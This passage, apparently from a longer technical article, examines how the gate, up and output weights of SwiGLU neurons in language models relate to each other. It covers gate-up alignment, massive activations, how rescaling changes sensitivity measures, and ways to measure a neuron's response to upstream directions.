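The last factor, g·Mu, is the average product of the two readings on actual text. If the inputs have a large average component in one direction, and g and u both overlap with that direction, the readings can be strongly related even when the weights are at right angles. The readings can also have the same sign most of the time even when the alignment is negative.

### Alignment in trained models

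Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosines between the three weight vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 2 and 3, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Yi families. This takes less than a minute per model because it needs only the weights. The absolute cosine between gate and up weights was mostly near zero, but almost every layer had many outliers. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, so a value of 0.5 is very unlikely to be chance.

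Their main interest was the relation between what a neuron reads and what it writes. They sorted neurons into six classes by comparing the output weights w with u and with g, counting a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size exceeded 0.5. The counts below are for OLMo-7B:

| Class | cos(u, w) | Size of cos(g, w) | Neurons | With alignment beyond ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | positive | large | 260 | 24 |
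| Conditional enrichment | positive | near zero | 122,347 | 674 |
| Depletion | negative | large | 847 | 243 |
| Conditional depletion | negative | near zero | 12,483 | 44 |
| Proportional change | near zero | large | 23,942 | 128 |
| Orthogonal output | near zero | near zero | 192,377 | not listed |

An enrichment neuron writes more of a direction that it detects, and a depletion neuron removes it. The conditional versions add or remove the direction u, using a gate that reads something else. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate weights, and the amount and sign depend on the up reading. Of the 159,879 neurons in the first five classes, only 1,113 (0.7%) have an alignment beyond ±0.5.

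In all 12 models, conditional enrichment was the most common of these five classes in the early-middle layers, while the last layers tended towards depletion. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add related facts to a concept and that the late ones remove information that is no longer useful for predicting the next token. They had not yet tested this by ablation.

The neurons they examined closely are less typical. They chose six from the last layers of OLMo-7B, one per class, mostly by looking for output weights that stand out for promoting or suppressing a few tokens. The alignments were 0.53, 0.48, −0.72, 0.50, −0.45 and −0.03. Six neurons are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone who picks neurons to study because they look interpretable should expect some to have a large cross term.

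### Double checking

Even if most neurons have g and u nearly at right angles, a neuron may still use both to detect a single concept rather than to combine two unrelated pieces of information. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It is possible because the concept's direction can lie between the two weight vectors. In the plane, for example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

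They argue that double checking makes detection more precise. Both readings are positive for half of all directions in the plane if g equals u, but for only a quarter if g and u are at right angles. (This count excludes the weak positive activations a SiLU neuron can also have when both readings are negative.) The neuron need not lose much sensitivity to the concept itself. At readings of 2 and 3, the perpendicular example neuron has a directional sensitivity of 3.56 along (1, 1)/√2, close to its maximum of 3.72.

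The clearest case of double checking in OLMo-7B is a neuron with an alignment of −0.03 that promotes the word "there". Both its gate weights and its up weights respond to words such as "here", and its largest activation was on the phrase "here or", just before "there". Two of Gerstner and Schütze's other examples, neurons for "well" and "these", have alignments of 0.48 and 0.50, so their gate and up weights are not close to perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable and that others may behave differently.

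### A neuron that defies its alignment

The depletion neuron with an alignment of −0.72 appears to be the "again" neuron from *GLUScope*, with the signs of u and w flipped. Gerstner and Schütze found that it often activates positively, although its alignment suggests it should mostly activate negatively. Its strongest positive activations tend to occur on punctuation before words like "meanwhile" or "instead", and they think the neuron may be suppressing "again" as a similar but wrong alternative.

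*GLUScope* reports a positive gate reading and a negative up reading for 67.7% of activations. If it is the same neuron, both readings are positive here for those activations. For Gaussian inputs, an alignment of −0.72 would make both readings positive only 12% of the time.

The difference reverses the effect of alignment on sensitivity. Under the Gaussian average, this neuron's expected squared gradient is about 1.5 times that of a perpendicular neuron for a ReLU or bilinear gate. But when both readings are positive and the alignment is negative, the cross term is negative and lowers the sensitivity. At readings of 2 and 3, with weights of length 1, the sensitivity would be 2.36, compared with 3.72 for a perpendicular neuron. To know whether a neuron's routes usually reinforce each other, we therefore need its readings on real text as well as its alignment.

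### What strong alignment does to large activations

For inputs of fixed length R, the activation of a bilinear neuron with unit weights ranges from −(1 − ρ)R²/2 to (1 + ρ)R²/2. Changing the weights from perpendicular to fully aligned therefore only doubles the largest possible positive activation, but it has a much greater effect on how often large activations occur. With Gaussian inputs, both readings exceed 3 for about 2 inputs in a million if g and u are perpendicular, and for about 1,350 in a million if they are equal.

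This matters for massive activations, the enormous first-token entries in the residual stream. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes these entries and the MLP in the second-to-last layer cancels them.

To explain how an MLP could produce such large values, Sun and colleagues compared the gate readings of a layer before and after SiLU, using 1,024 sentences. For the tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, SiLU left the vector of gate readings almost unchanged. Replacing SiLU(z) with z makes each neuron bilinear, and entry k of the MLP's output becomes a quadratic form:

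MLP(x)ₖ ≈ Σᵢ wᵢₖ(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) = x·Sₖx

Here i runs over the layer's neurons, wᵢₖ is entry k of neuron i's output weights, and Sₖ is a symmetric matrix built from the weights. The eigenvectors of Sₖ are the directions that it only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so. For the entries with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ was far larger than the rest. If s is its unit eigenvector, then

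MLP(x)ₖ ≈ λ(s·x)² = λd cos²(s, x)

where d is the model's width. (The last line of the paper's derivation leaves out the square.) Sun and colleagues call the MLP a directional quadratic amplifier: it responds enormously to inputs close to s and hardly at all to others. The affected entries shared nearly the same s, which explains why they spike together. At the first position, 99.65% of Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produced massive activations.

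The neurons responsible had unusually large output weights and nearly collinear gate and up weights. This alignment helps explain the single dominant eigenvalue. One bilinear neuron with unit weights contributes a matrix with eigenvalues (ρ + 1)/2 and (ρ − 1)/2, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gate weights g and the up weights u. If g and u are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, so one input direction contributes positively to the neuron's output and another contributes negatively. If g and u are equal, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so only one direction matters, and the neuron's sensitivity grows in proportion to the input's component along it.

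There are two limits to this account. First, SiLU rarely leaves the gate readings unchanged in other models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison for first tokens in six models:

| Model | Cosine before and after SiLU | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
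| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Only Llama-2-7B comes close to satisfying the assumption. But these figures cover every neuron in the layer, and SiLU shrinks all negative gate readings. A few neurons with large positive readings could still behave bilinearly and produce most of the spike.

Second, massive activations don't require gating. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with different MLP designs. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with ordinary GELU neurons, which have no gate-up alignment. Even a model with a purely linear layer in place of the MLP reached 688. Gate-up alignment is one way a network can amplify a signal, and trained SwiGLU models seem to use it, but it is not the underlying cause of massive activations.

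In *PowLU*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that SwiGLU's quadratic growth causes extreme values that destabilise training. They describe SwiGLU as x·SiLU(x), which approaches x² for large x. This formula describes the fully aligned case, in which the gate and up readings are equal. In their models, as in others, the two readings come from separate weights, so a large gate reading alone does not give a quadratic activation.

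Their replacement, PowLU, slows the growth of the gate. For positive gate readings z, it uses

φ(z) = z^(3/(√z + 1))·σ(z)

with σ the sigmoid, as before. For negative readings, it is the same as SiLU. In a large model training in FP8, an 8-bit number format with a narrow range, SwiGLU led to spikes in the loss after about 76,200 steps. A clipped version of SwiGLU delayed them until about step 77,000, and PowLU avoided them over the period shown. Models with 7.9 and 124 billion parameters performed about as well with PowLU as with SwiGLU on 17 benchmarks.

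These results support limiting the gate, but they do not show that alignment caused the spikes, because PowLU also limits the activations of perpendicular neurons. It changes those neurons' gradients too, in a way that the one-variable version of the function, where both readings are x, does not show. Jiang and colleagues prove that their function always increases for positive x, but only for this version. The gate factor φ(z) alone peaks at about 5.3 near z = 12.9 and then falls, so above that point the gate route of a PowLU neuron has the opposite sign from that of a SwiGLU neuron with the same weights.

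### Does training align the two weights?

Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, report that the angle between gate and up weights changes sensitivity for some neurons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in FP8, and training diverged after about 200 billion tokens. Keeping the inputs to the MLP's output weights in a more precise format prevented this, so they looked for neurons with unusually large activations.

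In one such neuron, g and u had almost no correlation after 8 billion tokens. The correlation rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, while the weight vectors grew longer, and it was still high at 330 billion. Another neuron developed a strong negative correlation, which is equivalent to a strong positive one because of the sign symmetry.

Fishman and colleagues also present a theorem to explain why this happens. They consider a neuron in a network trained with a penalty on the squared size of its weights. If the gate readings are all far from zero, the sigmoid inside SiLU is nearly constant around each of them, and the neuron behaves like a bilinear neuron with a fixed multiplier on each training example. When training has converged, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero, which gives

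u = Ag and g = Au

The symmetric matrix A is a weighted sum over the training examples. An example's weight is positive if a larger activation would reduce its loss and negative if a smaller one would.

Substituting one equation into the other gives g = A²g. Fishman and colleagues conclude that g and u must both be eigenvectors of A with an eigenvalue of 1 or −1, which would make them equal or opposite. This doesn't follow, because an eigenvector of A² need not be an eigenvector of A. For example, if A keeps the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second, then g = (1, 1) and u = (1, −1) satisfy both equations but are at right angles. The equations do imply that g and u have the same length.

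The conclusion does hold if every example that affects the neuron pushes its activation in the same direction, because A then cannot have both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues, so g and u must be equal or opposite. This condition is plausible for a neuron that produces one very large value. But if a neuron has to write in both directions, g and u can be perpendicular. For example, a bilinear neuron can compute x₁² − x₂² by multiplying x₁ − x₂ by x₁ + x₂, whose weight vectors are perpendicular.

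These findings don't conflict with Gerstner and Schütze's, because Fishman and colleagues measured alignment in a few neurons chosen for their extreme activations, whereas Gerstner and Schütze examined all neurons and found mostly small alignments with some outliers. Training length doesn't explain the difference, since the 12 models include the released Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as the outlier neuron needed to align.

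Some indirect evidence from a later model suggests that extreme activations depend on the gate and up readings being large in the same neuron. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts language model in which the outputs of a few experts grew without limit during training. Their gate and up readings were no different in overall size from those of normal experts. Alignment between the gate and up weights could produce this pattern, because it makes large gate readings coincide with large up readings without making either set larger overall. But the report does not give the alignments, so other explanations remain possible. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites work that found that gated units in general and normalisation layers amplify outliers, and that attributed outliers to poor signal propagation.

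### What an estimate loses by ignoring alignment

Some calculations leave out the cross term altogether. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied how small disturbances grow inside DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers. For each MLP, they computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry:

J(x) = W_down[diag(s)W_up + diag(d)W_gate]

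The rows of W_gate and W_up are the neurons' gate and up weights, and the columns of W_down are their output weights. The vectors s and d hold the weights of the up route and the gate route, so each row of the matrix in brackets is one neuron's input gradient. Jaca and colleagues summed the squares of all the entries of J and divided the sum by the model's width. This gives the average factor by which the MLP multiplies the squared length of a small disturbance in a random direction.

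Written out in full, the sum of squares is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)(∇aᵢ·∇aⱼ)

where i and j run over the neurons. Jaca and colleagues also derived a simpler estimate. It drops the terms that involve two different neurons, replaces the lengths of individual weight vectors with layer averages, and keeps only the gate and up terms of each neuron's squared gradient. They worked out the derivation for an ungated layer, in which a neuron has no cross term, and then split the result into two parts for SwiGLU. The cross term therefore disappeared without a test of its own.

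The estimate still followed the exact value closely through most of the network. The Gaussian average suggests why omitting the cross term caused little error. For a bilinear or ReLU gate, the omission lowers a neuron's expected squared gradient from 1 + ρ² to 1, where 1 is the value when the gate and up weights are perpendicular. If 99% of neurons had an alignment ρ of 0.05 and 1% had an alignment of 0.7, the omission would lower the layer's average by less than 1%.

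The errors for single neurons can be much larger. At readings of 2 and 3, an estimate from the gate and up terms alone is 3.716 whatever the alignment. This is 16% too low for an alignment of 0.5, 31% too high for −0.5, and 58% too high for −0.72, as in the "again" neuron.

A layer's average can also be misleading if a few aligned neurons dominate its output. The estimate was least accurate in the second and third layers, which Jaca and colleagues attribute to unusual tokens whose disturbances point along the MLP's most sensitive direction. Sun and colleagues also found neurons with collinear input weights and very large output weights in early layers, so the missing cross term may have contributed to the error. Jaca and colleagues do not report the alignments needed to check this. Restoring the term would require storing only one extra number per neuron, g·u.

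## How can sensitivities be compared across inputs, neurons and models?

The example neuron's sensitivity of 3.72 depends on the arbitrary scale of its weights. Multiplying its up weights u by 10 and dividing its output weights w by 10 raises the sensitivity to 37.2 without changing what the model computes. A raw gradient length therefore can't show that one neuron responds more strongly than another, or that a neuron became more responsive during training.

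### One function, many gradient lengths

Suppose that w has a length of 0.5 and that g and u are at right angles:

| Quantity | Original | u × 10, w ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate reading | 2 | 2 |
| Up reading | 3 | 30 |
| Activation | 5.285 | 52.85 |
| Sensitivity | 3.716 | 37.16 |
| Length of w | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Length of the vector written | 2.64 | 2.64 |

For any nonzero factor c, the new activation is φ(g·x)(cu·x) = c·a(x), so the input gradient becomes c∇a(x). The neuron then writes c·a(x)·(w/c) = a(x)w, as before. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives this symmetry for gated MLPs in general, with a separate factor for each neuron. The factors can be negative, and c = −1 is the sign flip from the previous section. Because each neuron has its own factor, a researcher could put a layer's neurons in any order of sensitivity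 without changing the model's predictions.

### Rescaling the gate

In most current models, rescaling a neuron's gate weights g can't be offset by rescaling its other weights. In a ReGLU neuron, dividing w by c exactly compensates for multiplying g by c, because ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) describes the same redundancy in ordinary ReLU networks. SiLU lacks this scaling property, so rescaling the gate weights of a SwiGLU layer changes its function, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out.

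Doubling g and halving w makes a SiLU neuron write 11% too much at an original gate reading of 2 and 56% too little at −1. A GELU neuron writes 2% too much and 86% too little at the same readings. No single change to w can correct both errors, so the length of g is a real property of these neurons. It determines how sharply the gate opens as the input changes.

A partial exception arises when the gate function is z·σ(βz) and β is trainable, as in Costello and Hsu's experiment. Multiplying all the gate weights in a layer by c and dividing β by c multiplies every gate output by c, and dividing w by c cancels that factor.

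Some models restrict the rescaling of u as well. DeepSeek-V4 clamps the up reading at 10, so if the example neuron had that clamp, an up reading of 30 would become 10 and the neuron would write a vector of length 0.88 instead of 2.64. gpt-oss adds 1 to the up reading, and this 1 does not grow with u, so the symmetry holds only if a bias compensates and no clamp takes effect.

### Which gradients change?

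Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested what this kind of rescaling does to gradients of the training loss, which pruning methods use to decide which parts of a network to remove. These are different from a neuron's input gradient, and they scale differently. For a positive c:

| Derivative | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Neuron's activation, with respect to the layer's input x | c |
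| Loss, with respect to the neuron's activation | 1/c |
| Loss, with respect to u | 1/c |
| Loss, with respect to w | c |
| Loss, with respect to g | 1 |
| Loss, with respect to the model's own input | 1 |

Kim calls the last of these an input gradient and correctly treats it as unaffected. In a test on an image classifier, rescaling attention weights left the loss gradients for the input pixels almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99998 for each image. This result doesn't carry over to a neuron's input gradient, because its numerator is an internal activation, and rescaling changes the units of that activation.

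For parameter gradients, Kim proved that rescaling can produce any ranking of components, including gated neurons, as long as the gradients involved are not zero. Let A and B be the squared lengths of the loss gradients for u and w. A score that combines them has the square

A/c² + Bc²

This has a minimum of 2√(AB) but no maximum, so a suitable c can make any neuron's value larger than any other's. Input sensitivity is even less constrained, because c can also make it arbitrarily small.

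Kim then rescaled the up and output weights in three layers of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with 5,632 SwiGLU neurons per layer, using factors between 0.125 and 10. This did not change the model's predictions, but it changed which neurons had the largest parameter gradients. In the median layer, only about 45 of the top 128 neurons were still in the top 128 after rescaling. Two random sets of 128 neurons would share about three.

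Those factors were a deliberate stress test. In eight public text and image models, Kim found that equalising the lengths of paired attention matrices needed factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. Kim's *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports a larger natural drift in Pythia 410M, where the lengths of the query and key matrices, which attention uses to match tokens, differed by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers. Neither finding covers gated neurons, so we can't assume that their scales are nearly equal. Anyone with the weights can check by computing the ratio of ‖u‖ to ‖w‖ for each neuron.

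Training history affects that ratio. The loss L is the same for every c, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, this gives u·∇ᵤL = w·∇_wL. If training took infinitely small gradient steps without weight decay, ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² would therefore keep its initial value. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) proves a theorem on conserved quantities of this kind in SwiGLU layers. Practical optimisers don't preserve ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² exactly, and Kim proved that standard ones also update equivalent models differently.

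In one of Kim's experiments, rescaling a 124-million-parameter model changed its validation loss by less than 0.0001, but after 5,000 more training steps its perplexity was 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the original. Two checkpoints can therefore compute the same function with different sensitivities, and then perform differently after further training.

Software can also change the scale after training. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) rescales and reorders weights to make the stored values more repetitive, which makes the file smaller. Raw sensitivities could differ between the original and compressed models even if both gave the same output for every input.

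### Choosing a scale

Three simple corrections remove the factor c.

**Multiplying the sensitivity by the length of w** gives ‖w‖‖∇a(x)‖, the greatest rate at which the vector the neuron writes, a(x)w, can change as x moves. For the example neuron, it is 0.5 × 3.716 = 1.86 in both versions. This is the best default for comparing neurons within a layer, because it measures a change in the residual stream. It also works for ReLU gates, where rescaling g changes the sensitivity too. But it doesn't measure how much the neuron's output affects later layers, and it doesn't account for the stream's growth with depth or Gemma's normalisation after the MLP.

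**Dividing by the activation's standard deviation** gives a ratio that stays fixed when u is rescaled, because rescaling multiplies both the sensitivity and the standard deviation by the size of c. If the example activation has a standard deviation of 1.5 over some dataset, the standardised sensitivity is 2.48, meaning that a small step along the gradient moves the activation by 2.48 standard deviations per unit of distance. This measure shows whether a change is large relative to the neuron's usual variation, but it hides how much the neuron contributes. For example, if two neurons have the same sensitivity of 3.72 and the same w, but standard deviations of 2 and 0.02, their standardised sensitivities are 1.86 and 186. The second neuron has the higher value even though its activation barely varies.

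The standard deviation also depends on the texts and token positions it is calculated over. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) standardised neuron activations separately for 20 kinds of position in Python code, based on the type of token and how far through the prompt it was, then selected the 5% of neurons that responded most to each programming construct. With fewer kinds of position, the selected sets had a median overlap of 73% to 87% with the original ones, depending on the division used. For 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs, again depending on the division, this changed the selected set more than generating new prompts did.

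**One option is to compare only the gradient's direction.** Dividing the gradient by its length leaves a unit vector that shows the mix of gate and up weights to which the neuron responds. A positive c does not change this vector, but a negative c reverses it, so comparisons between neurons should either ignore the sign or fix a convention for u and w. The direction does not show whether the neuron responds appreciably. At readings of 2 and 3, the example neuron's gradient points along (0.88, 0.47). At readings of −6 and 3, it points along (−0.93, −0.37), almost the opposite way, but is 93 times shorter. Averaging the two directions nearly cancels them, even though the neuron is practically shut at the second input.

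One correction Kim proposes for parameter gradients is to rescale each pair of weights to equal length. The equivalent for a neuron's sensitivity is ‖∇a‖√(‖w‖/‖u‖), which is 2.63 in the example. This measure is consistent, but its value has no direct meaning in terms of what the neuron writes.

A consistent ranking is not necessarily useful. Kim pruned attention heads in four rounds from two versions of the text model RoBERTa, and accuracy was 89.22% for the original and 89.95% for the rescaled version. When Kim balanced both versions first, the pruning removed the same heads from each, but accuracy was only 88.24%.

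### Averaging over tokens

A neuron's sensitivity varies from token to token, so comparing neurons usually means averaging. The mean of the gradient lengths, their root mean square and the length of the mean gradient can all differ, even with only two inputs:

| Gate and up readings at the two inputs | Mean length | Root mean square | Length of mean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) and (2, −3) | 3.716 | 3.716 | 1.762 |
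| (0, 3) and (0, −3) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (2, 3) and (−6, 3) | 1.878 | 2.628 | 1.838 |

In the first pair, the gradients are (3.272, 1.762) and (−3.272, 1.762). The up reading changes sign, so the gate routes cancel in the mean and only the up route remains. In the second pair, the gate reading is zero, so the up route is zero and the gate routes cancel again. The mean gradient is therefore zero, although the neuron has a nonzero gradient at both inputs.

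This cancellation also occurs outside contrived pairs. A bilinear neuron's gradient is (u·x)g + (g·x)u, which is linear in x, so its mean gradient equals its gradient at the mean input. For the Gaussian inputs of the previous section, the mean gradient is zero however g and u are aligned, while the root-mean-square sensitivity is at least 1.41.

The mean gradient is still the right quantity when a researcher adds the same small vector to x at every token, as in some forms of steering. The neuron's average activation then changes by that vector's dot product with the mean gradient. The root mean square instead measures the typical size of the response to small disturbances in random directions. It gives more weight to rare, strong responses: a neuron with a sensitivity of 4 on 5% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.2 and a root mean square of 0.89. Neither number shows that the sensitivity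 is 0 on 95% of tokens, so the fraction of tokens with appreciable sensitivity is also worth reporting.

We can square the directional sensitivity before averaging, which keeps information about direction and prevents opposite signs from cancelling. For the inputs (2, 3) and (2, −3), the root-mean-square sensitivity is 3.27 along g and 1.76 along u. The mean gradient points along u, even though the neuron responds more strongly to movement along g at both inputs.

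### Why the sign combinations need separate averages

Gerstner and Schütze built *GLUScope* because lists of a neuron's strongest activations mix the four combinations of gate and up signs. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens. For every neuron, they recorded how often each combination occurred, the average readings and activations within it, and the 16 texts with the most extreme values.

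The "again" neuron from earlier sections, number 9634 in the last layer, shows what a single average would hide:

| Gate reading | Up reading | Share of activations | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | The next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | "Again" is often a plausible next word |
| positive or negative | positive | 15.0% | No obvious pattern |

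The neuron's activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, but when both readings are negative they never exceed 1.58. Gerstner and Schütze note that a tool keeping only the largest positive activations would have missed these cases. Its top two examples would have been "door" (followed by "often") and the end of "volcanoes" (followed by "body").

An average gradient has the same problem. Consider only the cases with a negative up reading. Suppose for illustration that g and u are perpendicular unit vectors, that the up reading is always −2, and that the gate reading is always 1 when positive and −1 when negative. The up route's weight is then 0.731 when the gate reading is positive and −0.269 when it is negative. Weighted by the frequencies above, the average is 0.527, so raising the up reading raises the activation on average. But it lowers the activation in the cases related to "again", where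 the gate reading is negative. These cases make up a fifth of this sample but contribute only 4% of the mean gradient length.

It is therefore better to compute averages within each sign combination, report how often each one occurs, and combine the results only if the question requires it. For SiLU neurons, it also helps to split negative gate readings at −1.28, where the gate route changes sign. Comparing neurons requires a common convention for the sign of u, because flipping the signs of both u and w swaps the labels. One option is to choose the signs that make the cosine of g and u positive.

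*GLUScope*'s dataset already contains the average of φ(g·x) within each sign combination, which is the average weight of the up route. The gate route's average weight can't be recovered this way because it requires the product φ'(g·x)(u·x) at each token.

### All tokens or the strongest activations?

Averaging only over the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly makes it look more sensitive than it usually is. For a bilinear neuron with perpendicular weights of length 1 and readings p and q, the squared sensitivity is p² + q², which is at least twice the size of the activation, |pq|. At an activation of 50, the sensitivity is therefore at least 10. Selecting strong activations also excludes inputs where one reading is near zero, although the neuron can be quite sensitive there.

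On the other hand, an average over all tokens can mostly reflect how often the gate is open. Gerstner and Schütze found that the cosine of u and w has a strong negative correlation with how often a neuron's gate reading is positive. Neurons that write along their up weights therefore tend to have open gates less often, which can lower their average sensitivity even if they respond strongly when the gate is open.

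A random sample of all tokens is a better basis for comparing neurons than their strongest activations, provided the results are split by sign combination. The strongest activations are useful for the narrower question of what could have changed a neuron's output when it fired most strongly.

### Comparing checkpoints and models

The choice of scale can reverse a trend, as Wilam's study shows. Wilam measured concept profiles, not input gradients. For each Python construct, such as a `for` loop, Wilam took every neuron's average activation where the construct appeared and subtracted its average where the same word appeared in another role, such as inside a comment. These differences, one for each of the 147,456 SwiGLU neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, make up the construct's raw profile. The standardised profile expresses each activation in units of the neuron's ordinary spread before averaging.

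Between the early and late stages of pretraining, the length of the raw profile fell for 148 of 169 constructs, while the length of the standardised profile rose for 144. The results for `for` were:

| Training tokens | Raw length | Standardised length |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 184.5 | 239.6 |
| 83.9 billion | 143.0 | 270.9 |
| 2.03 trillion | 96.0 | 251.5 |

The two measures diverged because the neurons' ordinary spread shrank during training. Raw and standardised sensitivity could diverge in the same way. If a neuron's sensitivity fell from 4 to 3 while its activation's standard deviation fell from 2 to 1, its standardised sensitivity would rise from 2 to 3.

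Wilam concludes that the size of a response should be measured in raw units. This avoids mistaking a smaller spread for a stronger response, but the rescaling symmetry makes the scale of raw activations arbitrary. If u shrank during training while w grew to compensate, the raw profile would get shorter without any change in what the neurons write. Multiplying each neuron's entry by the length of its w would show whether this happened.

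Wilam's ablations also give reason for caution, because they show no sign that the neurons with the largest standardised responses mattered less as raw profiles shrank. Zeroing the top 5% of these neurons raised the loss more than zeroing random neurons did, by a median of 0.06 nats (a unit of prediction error) at 4.19 billion tokens and 0.40 at 2.03 trillion. However, the test covered only 16 constructs and selected the neurons anew at each checkpoint.

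Neurons in separately trained models cannot be matched by index, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. Researchers must either match them by what they do or compare whole distributions of sensitivities. The length of the input x also varies between models. With learned scales of 1, it is about 64 in a model of width 4,096 and 45 in one of width 2,048, so a step of length 1 is a larger relative change in the narrower model. Multiplying the sensitivity by ‖x‖ gives the response to a proportional change in x.

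Some analysis tools also fold the learned scales γ into g and u, which changes x and therefore the length of the input gradient. The gradient with respect to the residual stream is the same either way.

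## How is a neuron's connection to an upstream direction measured?

The length of a neuron's input gradient measures its response to a small step in the direction that increases its activation fastest. Few of the directions that earlier parts of the network write in match that one. To measure how strongly a neuron responds to one of these upstream directions, researchers use the weights alone, the slope of the activation along that direction at one input, or the average of that slope over many texts. These methods can give very different results for a gated neuron.

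### Directional sensitivity

Let d be a direction of length 1. (Earlier formulas used d for the model's width, which is n in this section.) The neuron's directional sensitivity is the dot product of d with the input gradient:

d·∇a(x) = φ'(g·x)(u·x)(g·d) + φ(g·x)(u·d)

The dot products g·d and u·d are the same for every input, but the factors multiplying them change. Dividing the result by the gradient's length gives the normalised form, the cosine between d and the gradient. This cosine measures how close d is to the direction the neuron is most sensitive to at that input.

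Take the example neuron, with g and u at right angles, and a direction that has a cosine of 0.474 with g and 0.880 with u:

| Gate reading, up reading | Gate route | Up route | Directional sensitivity | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 3.10 | 0.83 |
| 2, −3 | −1.55 | 1.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 0 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.88 |
| 0, 3 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| −6, 3 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.77 |

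The direction overlaps strongly with both weight vectors in every row, but at readings of 2 and −3 the two routes cancel and the neuron doesn't respond to the direction. The normalised value of −0.77 in the last row doesn't show how small the response is, because normalising removes the gradient's length.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) traces a model's predictions to input tokens by fixing a direction in the model's final hidden state. It then takes the gradient of the hidden state's component along that direction with respect to a token's embedding. The gradient's length gives the largest shift along the fixed direction that a small change of a given size to the embedding can cause. Directional sensitivity instead fixes the direction of the change.

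Upstream directions lie in the residual stream, so γ⊙g and γ⊙u replace g and u in the formula, and the result is divided by r. If d points largely along the residual stream vector, the correction for changes in r also matters.

### From weights alone to averages over text

The measure that takes the least computation uses only g·d and u·d, or the corresponding cosines. When d comes from an earlier component's output weights, Elhage and colleagues call such a product a virtual weight, because it acts like a direct connection between two layers that communicate only through the residual stream. An ordinary neuron has one virtual weight for each earlier neuron, while a gated neuron has two, one through the gate weights and one through the up weights. Two layers with 5,504 gated neurons each have about 30 million virtual weights of each kind between them.

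Virtual weights need no text, but they don't show whether either route is open or whether the routes reinforce each other. The derivative at one input does show this, though only for that input. Averaging over a dataset is the obvious next step, and it is cheaper than it looks. Write α for the gate route's weight, φ'(g·x)(u·x), and β for the up route's weight, φ(g·x). With bars for averages over tokens, the mean directional sensitivity is

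ᾱ(g·d) + β̄(u·d)

and the mean of its square is

(mean of α²)(g·d)² + (mean of β²)(u·d)² + 2(mean of αβ)(g·d)(u·d)

A researcher can therefore store five averages per neuron and later calculate both measures for any direction without rerunning the model. For the stream version, the researcher should divide α and β by r at each token before averaging.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
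| Cosines of d with g and u | Weights | Whether the routes are open, and whether they cancel |
| Directional sensitivity at one input | One run of the model | Every other input |
| Mean over a dataset | Two averages per neuron | Responses of opposite sign, which cancel |
| Root mean square over a dataset | Three averages per neuron | The sign of the response and how often it occurs |

Over the first two inputs in the example, (2, 3) and (2, −3), the mean is 1.55 and the root mean square is 2.19.

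These formulas also suggest how to combine the two virtual weights when no data is available. For a bilinear neuron with perpendicular unit weights and standard normal inputs, the root mean square sensitivity to d is √((g·d)² + (u·d)²). With a SiLU gate, the averages of α² and β² are about 0.38 and 0.36, so the same expression is still a good approximation up to a constant factor. It is a better summary than the larger of the two cosines, and much better than either cosine alone.

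Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, instead replace the changing gradient with two fixed directions, u + g and u − g, which they call the neuron's effective encoders. They argue that a gated neuron is nearly bilinear when its activation is large, and that it then responds selectively to u + g if the up reading is positive and to u − g if it is negative.

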